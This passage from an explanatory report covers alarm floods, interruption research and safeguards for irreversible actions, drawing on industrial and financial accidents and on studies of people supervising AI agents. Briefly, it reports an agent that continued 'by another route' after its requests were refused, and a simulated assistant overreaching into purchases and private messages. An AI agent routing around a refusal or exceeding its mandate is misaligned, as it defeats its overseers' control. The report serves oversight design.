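Besides the alarms, the case summary lists inadequate maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. The operators might have overlooked the closed valve even with few alarms. But finding it required comparing readings from different parts of the plant, which they could hardly do while acknowledging an alarm every few seconds.

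The same thing had happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

Alarms flooded operators again in 2022 at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, before a fatal fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the accident, about one every 12 seconds. Several operators shared them, so the rate for each was lower, but the flood lasted far longer than the one in the final minutes at Milford Haven. The Board concluded that the alarms contributed to delays and errors in handling an overflow of naphtha, a flammable liquid, into the fuel gas system. Its report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), names alarm flood as one of four safety issues.

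The refinery's new owner has since added guidance from EEMUA 191 to its rules on alarms. It now measures alarm floods daily and monthly and tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. A ten-minute count shows bursts of alarms that a daily total would hide.

### From twenty signals to six

Suppose a power dip at the night operator's plant sets off 20 signals within a minute. The designer can reduce that number in four steps.

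| Step | What changes | Signals left |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Every signal sounds and flashes | 20 |
| **Remove** | Six signals that need no action go to a log | 14 |
| **Rank** | The rest appear in order of consequence and time left | 14 |
| **Group** | Four signals from the loading bay become one | 11 |
| **Suppress** | Five effects of the stopped cooling pump move beneath it | 6 |

**Removing signals that need no action.** IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concludes from Milford Haven that plants should document the necessary response to each alarm and limit the number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor. If the engineers can't write down what the operator should do about a signal, it doesn't qualify as an alarm. A message that the emergency lighting has come on can go straight to the log, where an investigator can still find it.

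Some signals need action but come far too often. If an alarm sounds at 95 degrees and the reactor hovers around that temperature, the alarm may start and stop dozens of times. Engineers usually prevent this by letting it clear only at a lower temperature, such as 93. If the gap is too wide, the alarm stays on long after the problem has gone.

Ranking interruptions only by consequence or only by time left can cause avoidable losses. Suppose a reactor will run away in ten minutes, a tanker driver needs an answer in 40 seconds, and each decision takes half a minute. If the console ranks by consequence alone, the operator turns to the reactor first and loses the delivery, even though the reactor could have waited. Ranking by time alone works as long as she can meet every deadline. When she can't, she may lose the reactor because she spent the half-minute it needed on a delivery.

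When the operator can't meet every deadline, she should drop the alarm that would be least harmful to miss and take the others in order of deadline. A console can work this out if it has a measured response time for each alarm. Most alarm systems use a simpler method, where engineers give each alarm a fixed priority based on its consequence and the time usually available to respond. IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2 suggest making about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms are high priority, the label doesn't help the operator choose between them.

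A fixed priority goes out of date. A slow leak that is minor at nine o'clock, with an hour to spare, is an emergency by five to ten. But if the console keeps reordering the alarm list, the operator may select the wrong line just as it moves. The console could show the time left beside each alarm and reorder the list only after she finishes a task, unless an alarm can't wait that long.

The interface can group signals about the same event on one line. For example, one line can cover a tripped overfill probe, stopped filling, a transfer pump that is off and a closed barrier when all four concern the same stopped delivery. The group should take the priority and deadline of its most urgent signal. If a more serious signal joins the group, the interface should alert the operator again. Otherwise, an operator who has already read the line as "delivery stopped" could miss an overflowing tanker.

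**Suppressing the effects of a known cause.** When the cooling pump stops, low flow and low pressure follow within seconds. The operator can't fix them separately, so the console can display them as details beneath "cooling pump stopped". High reactor temperature is also an effect of the stopped pump, but it should stay visible because she has to respond by opening the valve.

Suppression is the most dangerous of the four steps because it relies on software to identify the cause correctly. At Milford Haven, the control system indicated that a shut valve was open. Designers could have written a rule to hide high-level alarms whenever the outlet valve appeared open, because the level should soon fall. That rule would have hidden the warning the operators needed. A second fault can also look like an effect of the first. For example, low flow is normal while the pump is off, but if it continues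 after the pump restarts, a pipe may be blocked.

The designer can limit these risks by having the console check the cause against more than one sensor and end the suppression after a set time. The console can also raise an alarm when an expected effect fails to appear. For example, if a reading shows that the pump has stopped but the flow reading is normal, one of the two is wrong. The console should never suppress a safety-critical alarm that needs its own response, whatever caused it.

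Six alarms in a minute are still a lot, but the operator has some chance of dealing with them if few others follow. Telephone calls, colleagues' questions and requests from AI agents also interrupt her, but alarm counts leave them out.

### Returning to an interrupted task

After an interruption, the operator has to find her place in the earlier task. Psychologists call the delay before her next useful action the resumption lag. In experiments by Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), people programming a simulated video recorder took longer to resume after longer or more demanding interruptions.

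Even a very short interruption can cause errors. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had people repeat a fixed series of small tasks in order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people then did the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. People had lost their place in the series, but they made no more errors than usual within each step.

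This kind of error is particularly worrying in a control room, where an operator who skips a step may open a valve before checking what is downstream. A designer who counts only the three seconds it takes to dismiss a dialog will underestimate how disruptive it is. However, the increases are relative, and the tasks were artificial. A real procedure has more reminders, such as a valve that is visibly open, so the same ratios may not apply.

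In related experiments, warnings and visible cues helped people resume interrupted tasks. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to Resume an Interrupted Task*, gave some people eight seconds' warning before an interruption and interrupted others at once. Those with a warning used the time to prepare, and they resumed faster. Those without one improved with practice, so the benefit may be smaller for someone whose work is interrupted all day. Altmann and Trafton (2004) reported that people also resumed faster when they could see cues to their place in the task just before the interruption.

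A console could therefore show a quiet notice a few seconds before it opens an agent's request, and keep the current step of an unfinished procedure marked on the screen. It could also hold non-urgent requests until the operator completes a step. None of this suits the cooling valve, because she has only 30 seconds to open it and an eight-second warning would take more than a quarter of that time.

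### Several agents and one developer

In the approval queue calculated earlier, each agent sent 20 requests an hour. One agent therefore interrupts the reviewer every three minutes, and three agents interrupt her every minute, which is about the rate at which alarms become a flood. Alarm limits don't apply directly to these requests, because a 33-second review is shorter than many alarm responses, but each request can still make her lose her place in other work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that include oversight saturating faster than people can intervene.

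Some software developers already supervise several coding agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation who regularly did this. They most often ran three sessions, and the most each person had supervised directly at one time ranged from three to eight. They usually started a second session because they were waiting for the first.

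All 14 found it hard to coordinate and monitor the sessions, and they could not read all the output. Long and colleagues cite a measurement of coding agents that wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of a word). An average adult reads about five tokens a second, so even one agent writes at least six times faster than its supervisor can read.

The developers watched for signs that an agent needed them, and most often stepped in when it finished a task, asked a question, hit an error, or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but these were the signs they missed most consistently. Some found out only when they happened to look at a window and saw that the agent had stopped.

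Returning to a session was difficult too. One developer concentrated on a single window for so long that they could no longer remember or find the instructions given in another. Seven of the 14 kept text files of decisions and results to help them resume. These accounts fit the laboratory findings, but they are self-reported, and nobody measured how long resuming took.

### What ParallelPilot changed

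Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside a developer's usual coding agents. Before work starts, it suggests which tasks can run in parallel and which would conflict because they change the same file. While the agents work, it saves their activity as a one-line summary, a longer account of changes and decisions, and the raw record. A dashboard shows a card for each task. When an agent asks a question, the card for its task turns yellow and blinks, and the developer can open the agent's own window from there to answer.

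The dashboard ranks and groups signals much as an alarm system does, and the saved summaries act as cues that help people resume. Long and colleagues tested the combination with 16 developers, who worked on two small applications for 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one without. Each application came with six tickets, or small programming jobs. They varied which application and which condition came first.

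| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Tickets completed, out of 6** | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| **Tickets per minute** | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| **Most agents used at once** | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| **Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7)** | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| **Switching sessions disrupted focus (1–7)** | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| **Felt in control (1–7)** | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and developers ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. All the differences in the table were statistically significant except the last. Developers also rated their success at redirecting an agent only slightly higher, at an average of 4.13 compared with 3.94. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement in either rating, but any gain was much smaller than the gain in noticing.

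The interviews suggest why. A yellow card shows that an agent has a question, but the developer still has to understand the code to answer it well. Some developers said that checking each session by hand had kept its details fresh in their minds, and that they lost this familiarity when the tool did the tracking. One said they were less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely with the tool. Nine developers saw no difference in how easy it was to verify the agents' output, four found it easier with the tool, and three found it easier without it.

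The extra speed is therefore weak evidence that one person can safely supervise another agent. The researchers checked that completed tickets matched real changes in the code, but nobody had to review the code systematically, so a developer could have missed an agent's subtle error without consequence. Twenty minutes is also too short for developers to forget much. Long and colleagues tested the planning, records and dashboard together, and the developers who used them also watched a short video about supervising agents, so it is unclear how much the dashboard contributed. Six of the eight who started with the tool later applied what they had learned when working without it, which suggests that the advice alone had some value. This carryover may also have narrowed the measured difference.

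A blinking card is also too strong a signal for most of what agents report to an operator with safety-critical controls. A designer could adapt the alarm rules to the four signs roughly as follows.

| Agent's state | How to signal it |
|---|---|
| **Finished, and nothing is waiting for the result** | A quiet mark on the card |
| **Has a question but can continue other work** | An entry in the list of questions, with no sound |
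| **Stopped by a question, an error or a long delay** | An alert at the operator's next pause |
| **Needs an answer soon to prevent harm** | An immediate alarm, ranked with the plant's other alarms |

Nobody has tested this scheme. Like remote assistance for cars, it would miss an agent that does the wrong thing without detecting a problem.

### When an agent should ask

An agent with a question may be able to answer it without interrupting anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the decision to ask. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept for a purchase. In each period, it can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and keep working while it waits. The manager is available only some of the time and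 answers at most one question per period.

A failed search makes the next one less promising. If the records contain the answer with probability *p*, and a search finds an answer that is there with probability *α*, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)*ᵏ* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)*ᵏ*]

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance falls from 30% on the first attempt to 21% on the second and 14% on the third. An agent with nothing else to do should search until a certain number of failures and then ask. After asking, it should keep searching while the manager is away, as long as

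*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of a search, *η* the cost of the manager's time for an answer, *w* the cost of each period's delay, and *a* the chance that the manager is available in a given period. The left side is what a search saves on average. If the search succeeds, the agent withdraws its question, which avoids both the answer and an expected wait of 1/*a* periods.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work can do best by asking the manager early, even though it could keep busy without an answer. The manager can answer while the agent works, so asking holds nothing up, whereas searching would take time from the work. An agent with nothing else to do loses less by searching first.

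The option to withdraw a question can also lead agents to ask more. In one example, it cuts the average total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well agents use a person's time. But for an operator beside a reactor, a reduction of 0.05 might not justify the extra interruptions. The model assigns a fixed cost to each notification, while the laboratory results suggest that how much a notification disrupts the operator depends on what she is doing when it arrives.

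### Why agents can't be ranked one at a time

Wang and colleagues show with a small example that no rule for scoring each question on its own task alone, such as by urgency, always gives the highest score to the question the manager should answer first.

The manager is available in every period. Each period of delay costs 4 units for task A and 1 unit for task B. A search has a 75% chance of finding the answer for task A and a 10% chance for task B. Each search costs 0.01 units, and asking and answering a question costs 0.10 units in total. While the manager answers one agent's question, the other agent searches.

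In the first period, both tasks are open, so the penalty is 4 + 1 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 5.11 whichever question she answers. If she answers A, there is a 90% chance that B stays open and adds another 1.10, which averages 0.99. If she answers B, there is a 25% chance that A stays open and adds another 4.10, which averages about 1.03. She should answer A first, but the difference is small.

Now add task C, which costs 0.5 units per period and which only she can resolve.

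| Average cost | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| **A and B only** | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| **A, B and C** | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With C present, she should answer B first. If she starts with A, both B and C will probably still need her. If she starts with B, A's own search will probably succeed, and she can then turn to C immediately. Adding C therefore reverses the order of A and B, although neither task has changed. A score based on each task alone cannot produce both orders.

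Alarm priorities that engineers fix in advance are scores of this kind. A simple score can still work well on average, but the result gives a reason to review priorities for groups of alarms that occur together, particularly when some of the problems may resolve themselves.

### Pricing the delay between pairs

The best plan for a whole set of tasks takes too long to compute once there are more than a few, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each task. Wang and colleagues therefore consider the tasks two at a time. Their Pairwise Coordination Policy works as follows:

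1. For each task *i*, it calculates the lowest expected cost *Vᵢ* if that task had the manager to itself.
2. For each pair, it calculates the lowest expected cost *Vᵢⱼ* if the two tasks shared her.
3. It takes the difference, Δ*ᵢⱼ* = *Vᵢⱼ* − *Vᵢ* − *Vⱼ*, as the price of sharing her.
4. It estimates the future cost of any situation by adding all the single-task costs and all the pair prices.
5. In each period, it chooses the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost, then repeats the calculation when it knows what happened.

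Suppose two agents have no other work and can only wait for the manager, who is available half the time. One agent loses 4 units per period of delay and the other loses 1. The manager should first answer the agent who loses more. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the manager adds a loss of 2 units. The loss from each question therefore includes the delay it causes other agents, so agents search more and ask less when the manager is in demand.

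Wang and colleagues compared the policy with three simple rules on 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks. The policy's average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order. Its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible.

Those three rules are easy to beat because none of them takes account of both the cost of a search and its chance of success. A fairer baseline is a version of the policy that considers both but leaves out the pair prices, and the full policy saved only 1.1% on average compared with it. Most of the 18 to 31% saving therefore came from each agent choosing sensibly between searching and asking. The pair prices helped more in larger simulations, saving 12% with 48 tasks.

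In a small trial, language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks while a script played the manager. The agents made no errors. When searches were costly and the manager was rarely available, the full policy saved 11% compared with the version without pair prices, but this figure is very uncertain because the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. The two versions cost exactly the same when searches were costly and the manager was always available.

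The policy also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong estimates, its average cost stayed within 1% of the best possible, but in the worst case it was about 10% higher. A company could estimate availability from its logs, though availability on a night shift with a reactor alarm will be very different from the average.

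Using the policy for approval requests would raise a more basic problem. The night operator's agent could look up whether a retention policy covers the old log files, but it would still need her permission to delete them. If it treats an old approval as permission for a new deletion, it bypasses her.

The model also assumes that every human answer is correct. If wrong answers were equally likely at any workload, a designer could add the average harm per answer to the fee for each answer. If 2% of answers were wrong and each error did 100 units of harm, this would add 2 units to the fee, which was 0.5 in the synthetic cases. But a hurried operator probably makes more errors, so the right fee would rise with the number of requests waiting. A policy that doesn't account for this could keep the queue short by sending her questions faster than she can think about them.

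## Guarding actions that cannot be undone

A hurried operator will sometimes give a wrong answer, and the harm depends partly on what happens before that answer takes effect. A designer can make the wrong action impossible, leave time to take it back, or require an extra step to carry it out.

### Five kinds of guard

An interlock blocks an action while the system is in the wrong state. For example, the overfill protection at the loading bay stops the filling whatever the driver believes about his tanker. An interlock works against both slips and mistakes because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement at that moment. But its sensor has to work, and its designers must have foreseen the wrong state. If the probe is faulty, the interlock stops the filling of a tanker that still has room, so plants provide an override.

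The next best guard is to make the action reversible, or to delay it so that someone can cancel it. Separating arming from execution requires two different movements, such as lifting a cover and then pressing the button under it, so a sleeve brushing the panel will rarely trigger the action. A specific confirmation names the action or makes the operator type the name of what it will affect. The weakest guard is a generic "Are you sure?" box.

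| Guard | Error it stops | Error it lets through | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interlock** | Any use in a state the designers ruled out | Wrong use in a permitted state | May block an action that the emergency requires |
| **Undo or delay** | Errors that someone notices in time | Errors that nobody notices until later | None for undo, but a delay also holds up correct actions |
| **Arming, then execution** | Accidental touches and most single slips | Mistakes, and slips in a well-practised sequence | A few seconds, unless the operator arms the control in advance |
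| **Typed or specific confirmation** | Slips such as choosing the wrong file | Most mistakes | Several seconds, more if she mistypes |
| **"Are you sure?"** | Some accidental presses | Most mistakes and many slips | A second or two |

A designer should consider each direction of a control separately, because the strongest guard isn't always the right one. The night operator has 30 seconds to open the cooling valve, and opening it needlessly may only spoil a batch, so opening should take a single movement. Closing it while the reactor is hot is far more dangerous, and an interlock could prevent that.

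### Why confirmation catches few mistakes

A confirmation step requires the same operator to decide again a moment later. If she slipped and chose an action she didn't intend, a prompt that names the action gives her a chance to notice. For example, she may stop if she meant to delete last year's logs and the prompt reads "Delete 340 files from this year". If she made a mistake and intended the wrong action, the prompt describes what she means to do, so reading it carefully won't change her answer unless it contains a fact she lacked, such as that an investigator opened 12 of the files yesterday.

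Even slips get past a confirmation prompt once operators answer it by habit. Someone who confirms dozens of harmless deletions a shift soon clicks "delete" and "confirm" in one movement. Having to type the item's name interrupts this habit. A 12-character name takes about four seconds at 40 words a minute, but she can retype it from the screen without checking that it is the right one.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

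At 8:07 on 13 January 2018, during a drill, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to the public's phones, televisions and radios.

The menu in Hawaii's missile alert software made it easy to choose the wrong option. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, describes a drop-down list with one option for sending a test message inside the agency and another for sending a real alert to the public. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation of early findings by the FCC, the US communications regulator, reports that the software displayed the same "Are you sure" question for both and didn't show the text of the message again. Other agencies commonly keep live alerts behind a separate login or in a separate program.

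But the officer who sent the alert may not have made a slip. The recording that started the drill began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the words "This is not a drill". The officer reported hearing only those words. The FCC's final report concludes that the officer believed the threat was real, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Wiley had earlier been more cautious because the officer refused an interview, though he noted that the officer had correctly remembered the phrase.

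Oliveira recommended that the prompt name the action, for example by asking whether the user wants to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". This would help an officer who had picked the wrong line, but an officer who thought a missile was coming would still have clicked yes. The change is worth making anyway, because people do pick the wrong option. Monterey Park, a city in California, sent a live message when it meant to send a test, according to *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security.

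Hawaii's software had a cancel function, which staff used at 8:12. It stopped the alert from reaching more phones, but it couldn't recall the messages people had already seen or tell them that the alarm was false. The agency had never prepared a second message to do that, and it didn't send one until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. It spent part of that time consulting FEMA, the federal emergency agency. Oliveira found that staff wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA, whereas officials told DHS OIG that they knew they didn't need permission but wanted advice.

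When an action can't be reversed, the designer should prepare a correction along with it, and the correction shouldn't depend on the person who made the error. When a colleague told the officer to cancel the alert, the officer didn't respond, and another employee had to take over the mouse. Monterey Park's software had no way to cancel a message at all. FEMA had recommended cancel and preview functions to software vendors in 2015 but had not required them.

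### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The error began as a slip, but the software then helped mislead the trader about the basket's value. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader checked a field that normally shows this value. The price feed was down, so the program used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

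A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most of the warnings were about individual stocks, and reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The warning about the total value could have exposed the error, but market data was missing, so it displayed a message that the total "cannot be found". The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the override without scrolling down.

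The override did not apply to hard blocks, which are interlocks that no trader can dismiss. These removed 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. A "Final Trade Confirmation" box then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK". Confirmation can therefore fail even when the prompt displays the information needed to catch the error. This box appeared immediately after a check had seemed to confirm the right amount and the trader had dismissed many warnings.

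Selling the shares gradually limited the loss by leaving time to cancel the order. After a few more automatic blocks, $189 billion of orders went to a program that would sell in small slices over the day, and further controls suspended most of them as they ran. The trader noticed an unexpected position in a risk display at 9:07, 11 minutes after placing the order, and canceled it three minutes later after several attempts. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

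A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and it stood at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the London desk had none. Even the New York limit was about 70 times the intended trade, so it would have allowed an order of $580 million, with one zero too many. An interlock set far above normal use stops only very large errors. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and a second British regulator fined it a further £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

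### Three approvals for Revlon

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 ruling describes how three people missed the error.

Citibank's software required staff to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account by filling in three fields. The contractor who entered the payment filled in only one, labelled "principal", and believed that was enough. A second contractor, who checked the entry, and a Citibank manager, who approved it, believed the same. The manager's approval noted that the principal was going to the internal account.

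The software then showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but did not include the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning matched what everyone expected, and the contractor clicked yes. The prompt "$894 million will leave the bank" would have given them a reason to stop.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Judge Furman ruled that they could. *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022, partly because the circumstances were odd enough to alert the lenders to the error. Recovering the payment took two years of litigation, so for design purposes it was irreversible.

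### Does a second person solve the problem?

After its false alert, Hawaii's agency adopted a two-person rule for both tests and real alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). That rule would probably have prevented the false alert, because the other officers in the room had heard the word "exercise" and knew it was a drill. At Citibank, by contrast, the second and third people had no information that the first person lacked.

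Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous requests. If their errors are independent, two reviewers in a row miss only 1%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a misleading screen that every reviewer misreads, 5% of dangerous requests get through however many people review them. Two reviewers then miss about 5.3%, and a third reduces this only to about 5%. Correcting the screen would prevent far more misses than adding the third reviewer.

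Hospitals have tested double-checking more than most workplaces, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. But it cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking prevents more administration errors than a single check. Most of the comparisons in that review didn't establish whether the second check was independent, so they can't show that independent checks are ineffective.

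In practice, few double-checks are independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, describes observations in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks brought no significant reduction in errors. Staff may also skip much of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise on giving opioids safely, participants carried out a median of one of seven double-check items. The most common was checking the dose, which 48% did.

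Sharing a task can also make each person try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment that compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. The second group checked the automation significantly less often and was more likely to miss unexpected failures. The effect was smaller in a third group, who were told that the experimenters would track each person's performance and report it back.

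In a similar experiment, the total number of checks made by two partners did not differ significantly from the number made by one person alone. Dietlind Helene Cymek also compared single and shared monitoring in the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), and examined whether individual feedback restores the lost effort. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch found a similar loss among people who inspected circuit boards after a robot, so the partner need not be human.

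The loss can cancel all the benefit of a second person. If sharing the work raises each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 32%, two reviewers whose errors are otherwise unrelated will together miss about 10%, the same as one working alone. These were laboratory tasks with little at stake, so the loss may be smaller among professionals. But at Citigroup, the desk covering for the usual monitoring team didn't escalate 284 alerts about the trader's orders, and a separate team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

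### What makes a check independent

A check is independent when the second person could reach a different answer and gets no hint from the first about which answer to give. For medicines, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order, and look at the first nurse's result only after finishing. On an approval screen, the second reviewer should likewise record a decision before seeing the first reviewer's answer or comments. Given the results of the monitoring experiments, the company should also tell reviewers that it will assess each of them separately.

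Having two people check separately is not enough if both rely on the same faulty source. Two nurses who independently read the same misprinted order will probably agree on the wrong dose. At Citibank, a third person who had never spoken to the other two could still have misunderstood the three fields. A better check would have compared the amount about to leave the bank with the interest due under the loan agreement, because that comparison requires no knowledge of the fields.

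This kind of check takes time, so it suits a payment due by the end of the day much better than a cooling valve. Hawaii's two-person rule also delays real missile warnings, which now require a second officer.

### Making an agent's actions reversible

Designers often have more freedom with AI agents than with a valve, because software can easily copy a file or hold a message. The following measures are inferences from the cases above and need testing with the agents and tools in question.

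With a **staging area**, the agent changes a copy, and the live system stays as it was until someone applies the changes. For deletions, the agent can move files to a holding area that empties after 30 days. The night operator's disk is almost full, and moving files to another folder on the same disk frees no space. Her holding area has to be on a different disk, and the agent has to start early enough to finish the transfer.

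**Delayed sending.** The software can hold an agent's emails and payments for ten minutes so that the operator can cancel them. But the delay helps only if something reveals the error in that time. The Citigroup trader noticed because the first sales had already changed the figures on another display. A held email changes nothing, so the screen could show its recipients and attachments while it waits. For a mailing to 1,000 people, the software could send ten messages first and pause. That limits the damage from a wrong price, but not from a confidential file, which does harm as soon as one outsider opens it.

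A backup can reverse a deletion, but not a payment or a disclosure. The agent must not be able to delete the backup too, so the backup needs to be protected by credentials the agent doesn't have. Someone must also have tested restoring it. If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent damages a database at noon, restoring the backup loses 12 hours of everyone's work.

**Limited credentials.** Credentials are the passwords or keys that let an agent use other systems, and limiting them creates an interlock. If the agent's account can delete files only in the log folder, a misread approval can't make it delete the customer records. The server has to enforce the limit, because the agent might not follow an instruction to stay in the folder. The agent can still delete the wrong logs, so this works best alongside a holding area.

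Suppose three agents together send a reviewer 60 requests an hour, and a fifth of these are irreversible. That is 144 irreversible requests in a twelve-hour shift. If 1% of them are dangerous and she approves 20% of the dangerous ones, she will let through an irreversible error about once every three or four shifts. If staging, backups and delays make three-quarters of the irreversible requests reversible, she will do so about once every 14 shifts with the same accuracy.

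Limits need regular review as well. Citigroup had a control that suspended sales of a stock when its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, it raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the accident two years later. If an operator widens an agent's permissions to get through a busy night, the software should restore the old limits when her shift ends.

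## Deciding which actions of an AI agent need approval

Staging, backups and narrow credentials reduce the number of agent actions that can do lasting harm, but some always remain. The designer must choose who decides whether each of these goes ahead. Four arrangements are common, and many products combine them.

| Arrangement | What the person does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Asking about every action** | Allows or refuses each action as it comes up | She gets so many requests that she stops reading them |
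| **Standing rules** | Decides in advance to allow a kind of action, forbid it or be asked | A rule is too broad, or only postpones the decision |
| **Automated review with escalation** | Decides only the cases that a classifier (software that sorts actions by risk) passes to her | The classifier lets a dangerous action through and nobody sees it |
| **Checkpoints** | Reviews a plan, or the work so far at the end of a stage | The harm happens between two checkpoints |

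### What practitioners do with requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent.

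Participants were more careful with some actions than others. When an agent tried to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 76.6% looked more closely, and 63.6% did when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone was more willing to allow read-only access, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. Only 22.4% refused blanket permission because they preferred to be asked each time.

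These are self-reports from people recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the real share who read carefully is probably lower. Still, practitioners already sort requests by risk, and a system that asks for every approval in the same way doesn't help them do this.

After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests for approval, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one command or ruling out a whole approach.

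### Rules that people write themselves

Standing rules seem to offer a good way to reduce approval requests without giving up control. Yan tested them with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions in a day of travel. The assigned tasks required 11 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

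One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model had already sorted the actions, letting eight run and sending ten to the participant. The third group began by writing a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked every time | Automated review | Own rules |
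|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Overreach blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| **Requests per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Time spent on permissions** | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every action, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut requests by 40%, but the time saved was too uncertain to count as a gain, partly because people spent time writing the rules.

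The experiment didn't test what happens when automated review misses an overreach action, because the model sent all seven to the participant.

### Why the rules protected people less

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so under most rules they still had to decide when an action came up. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, participants were asked about 199 under "ask" rules. They personally approved 133 of these, which was most of the 148 overreach actions that ran. The other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

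The weakness was in the answers people gave after writing the rules. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. If they had approved each kind of action at that group's rate, the rules would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, practically the same as asking every time.

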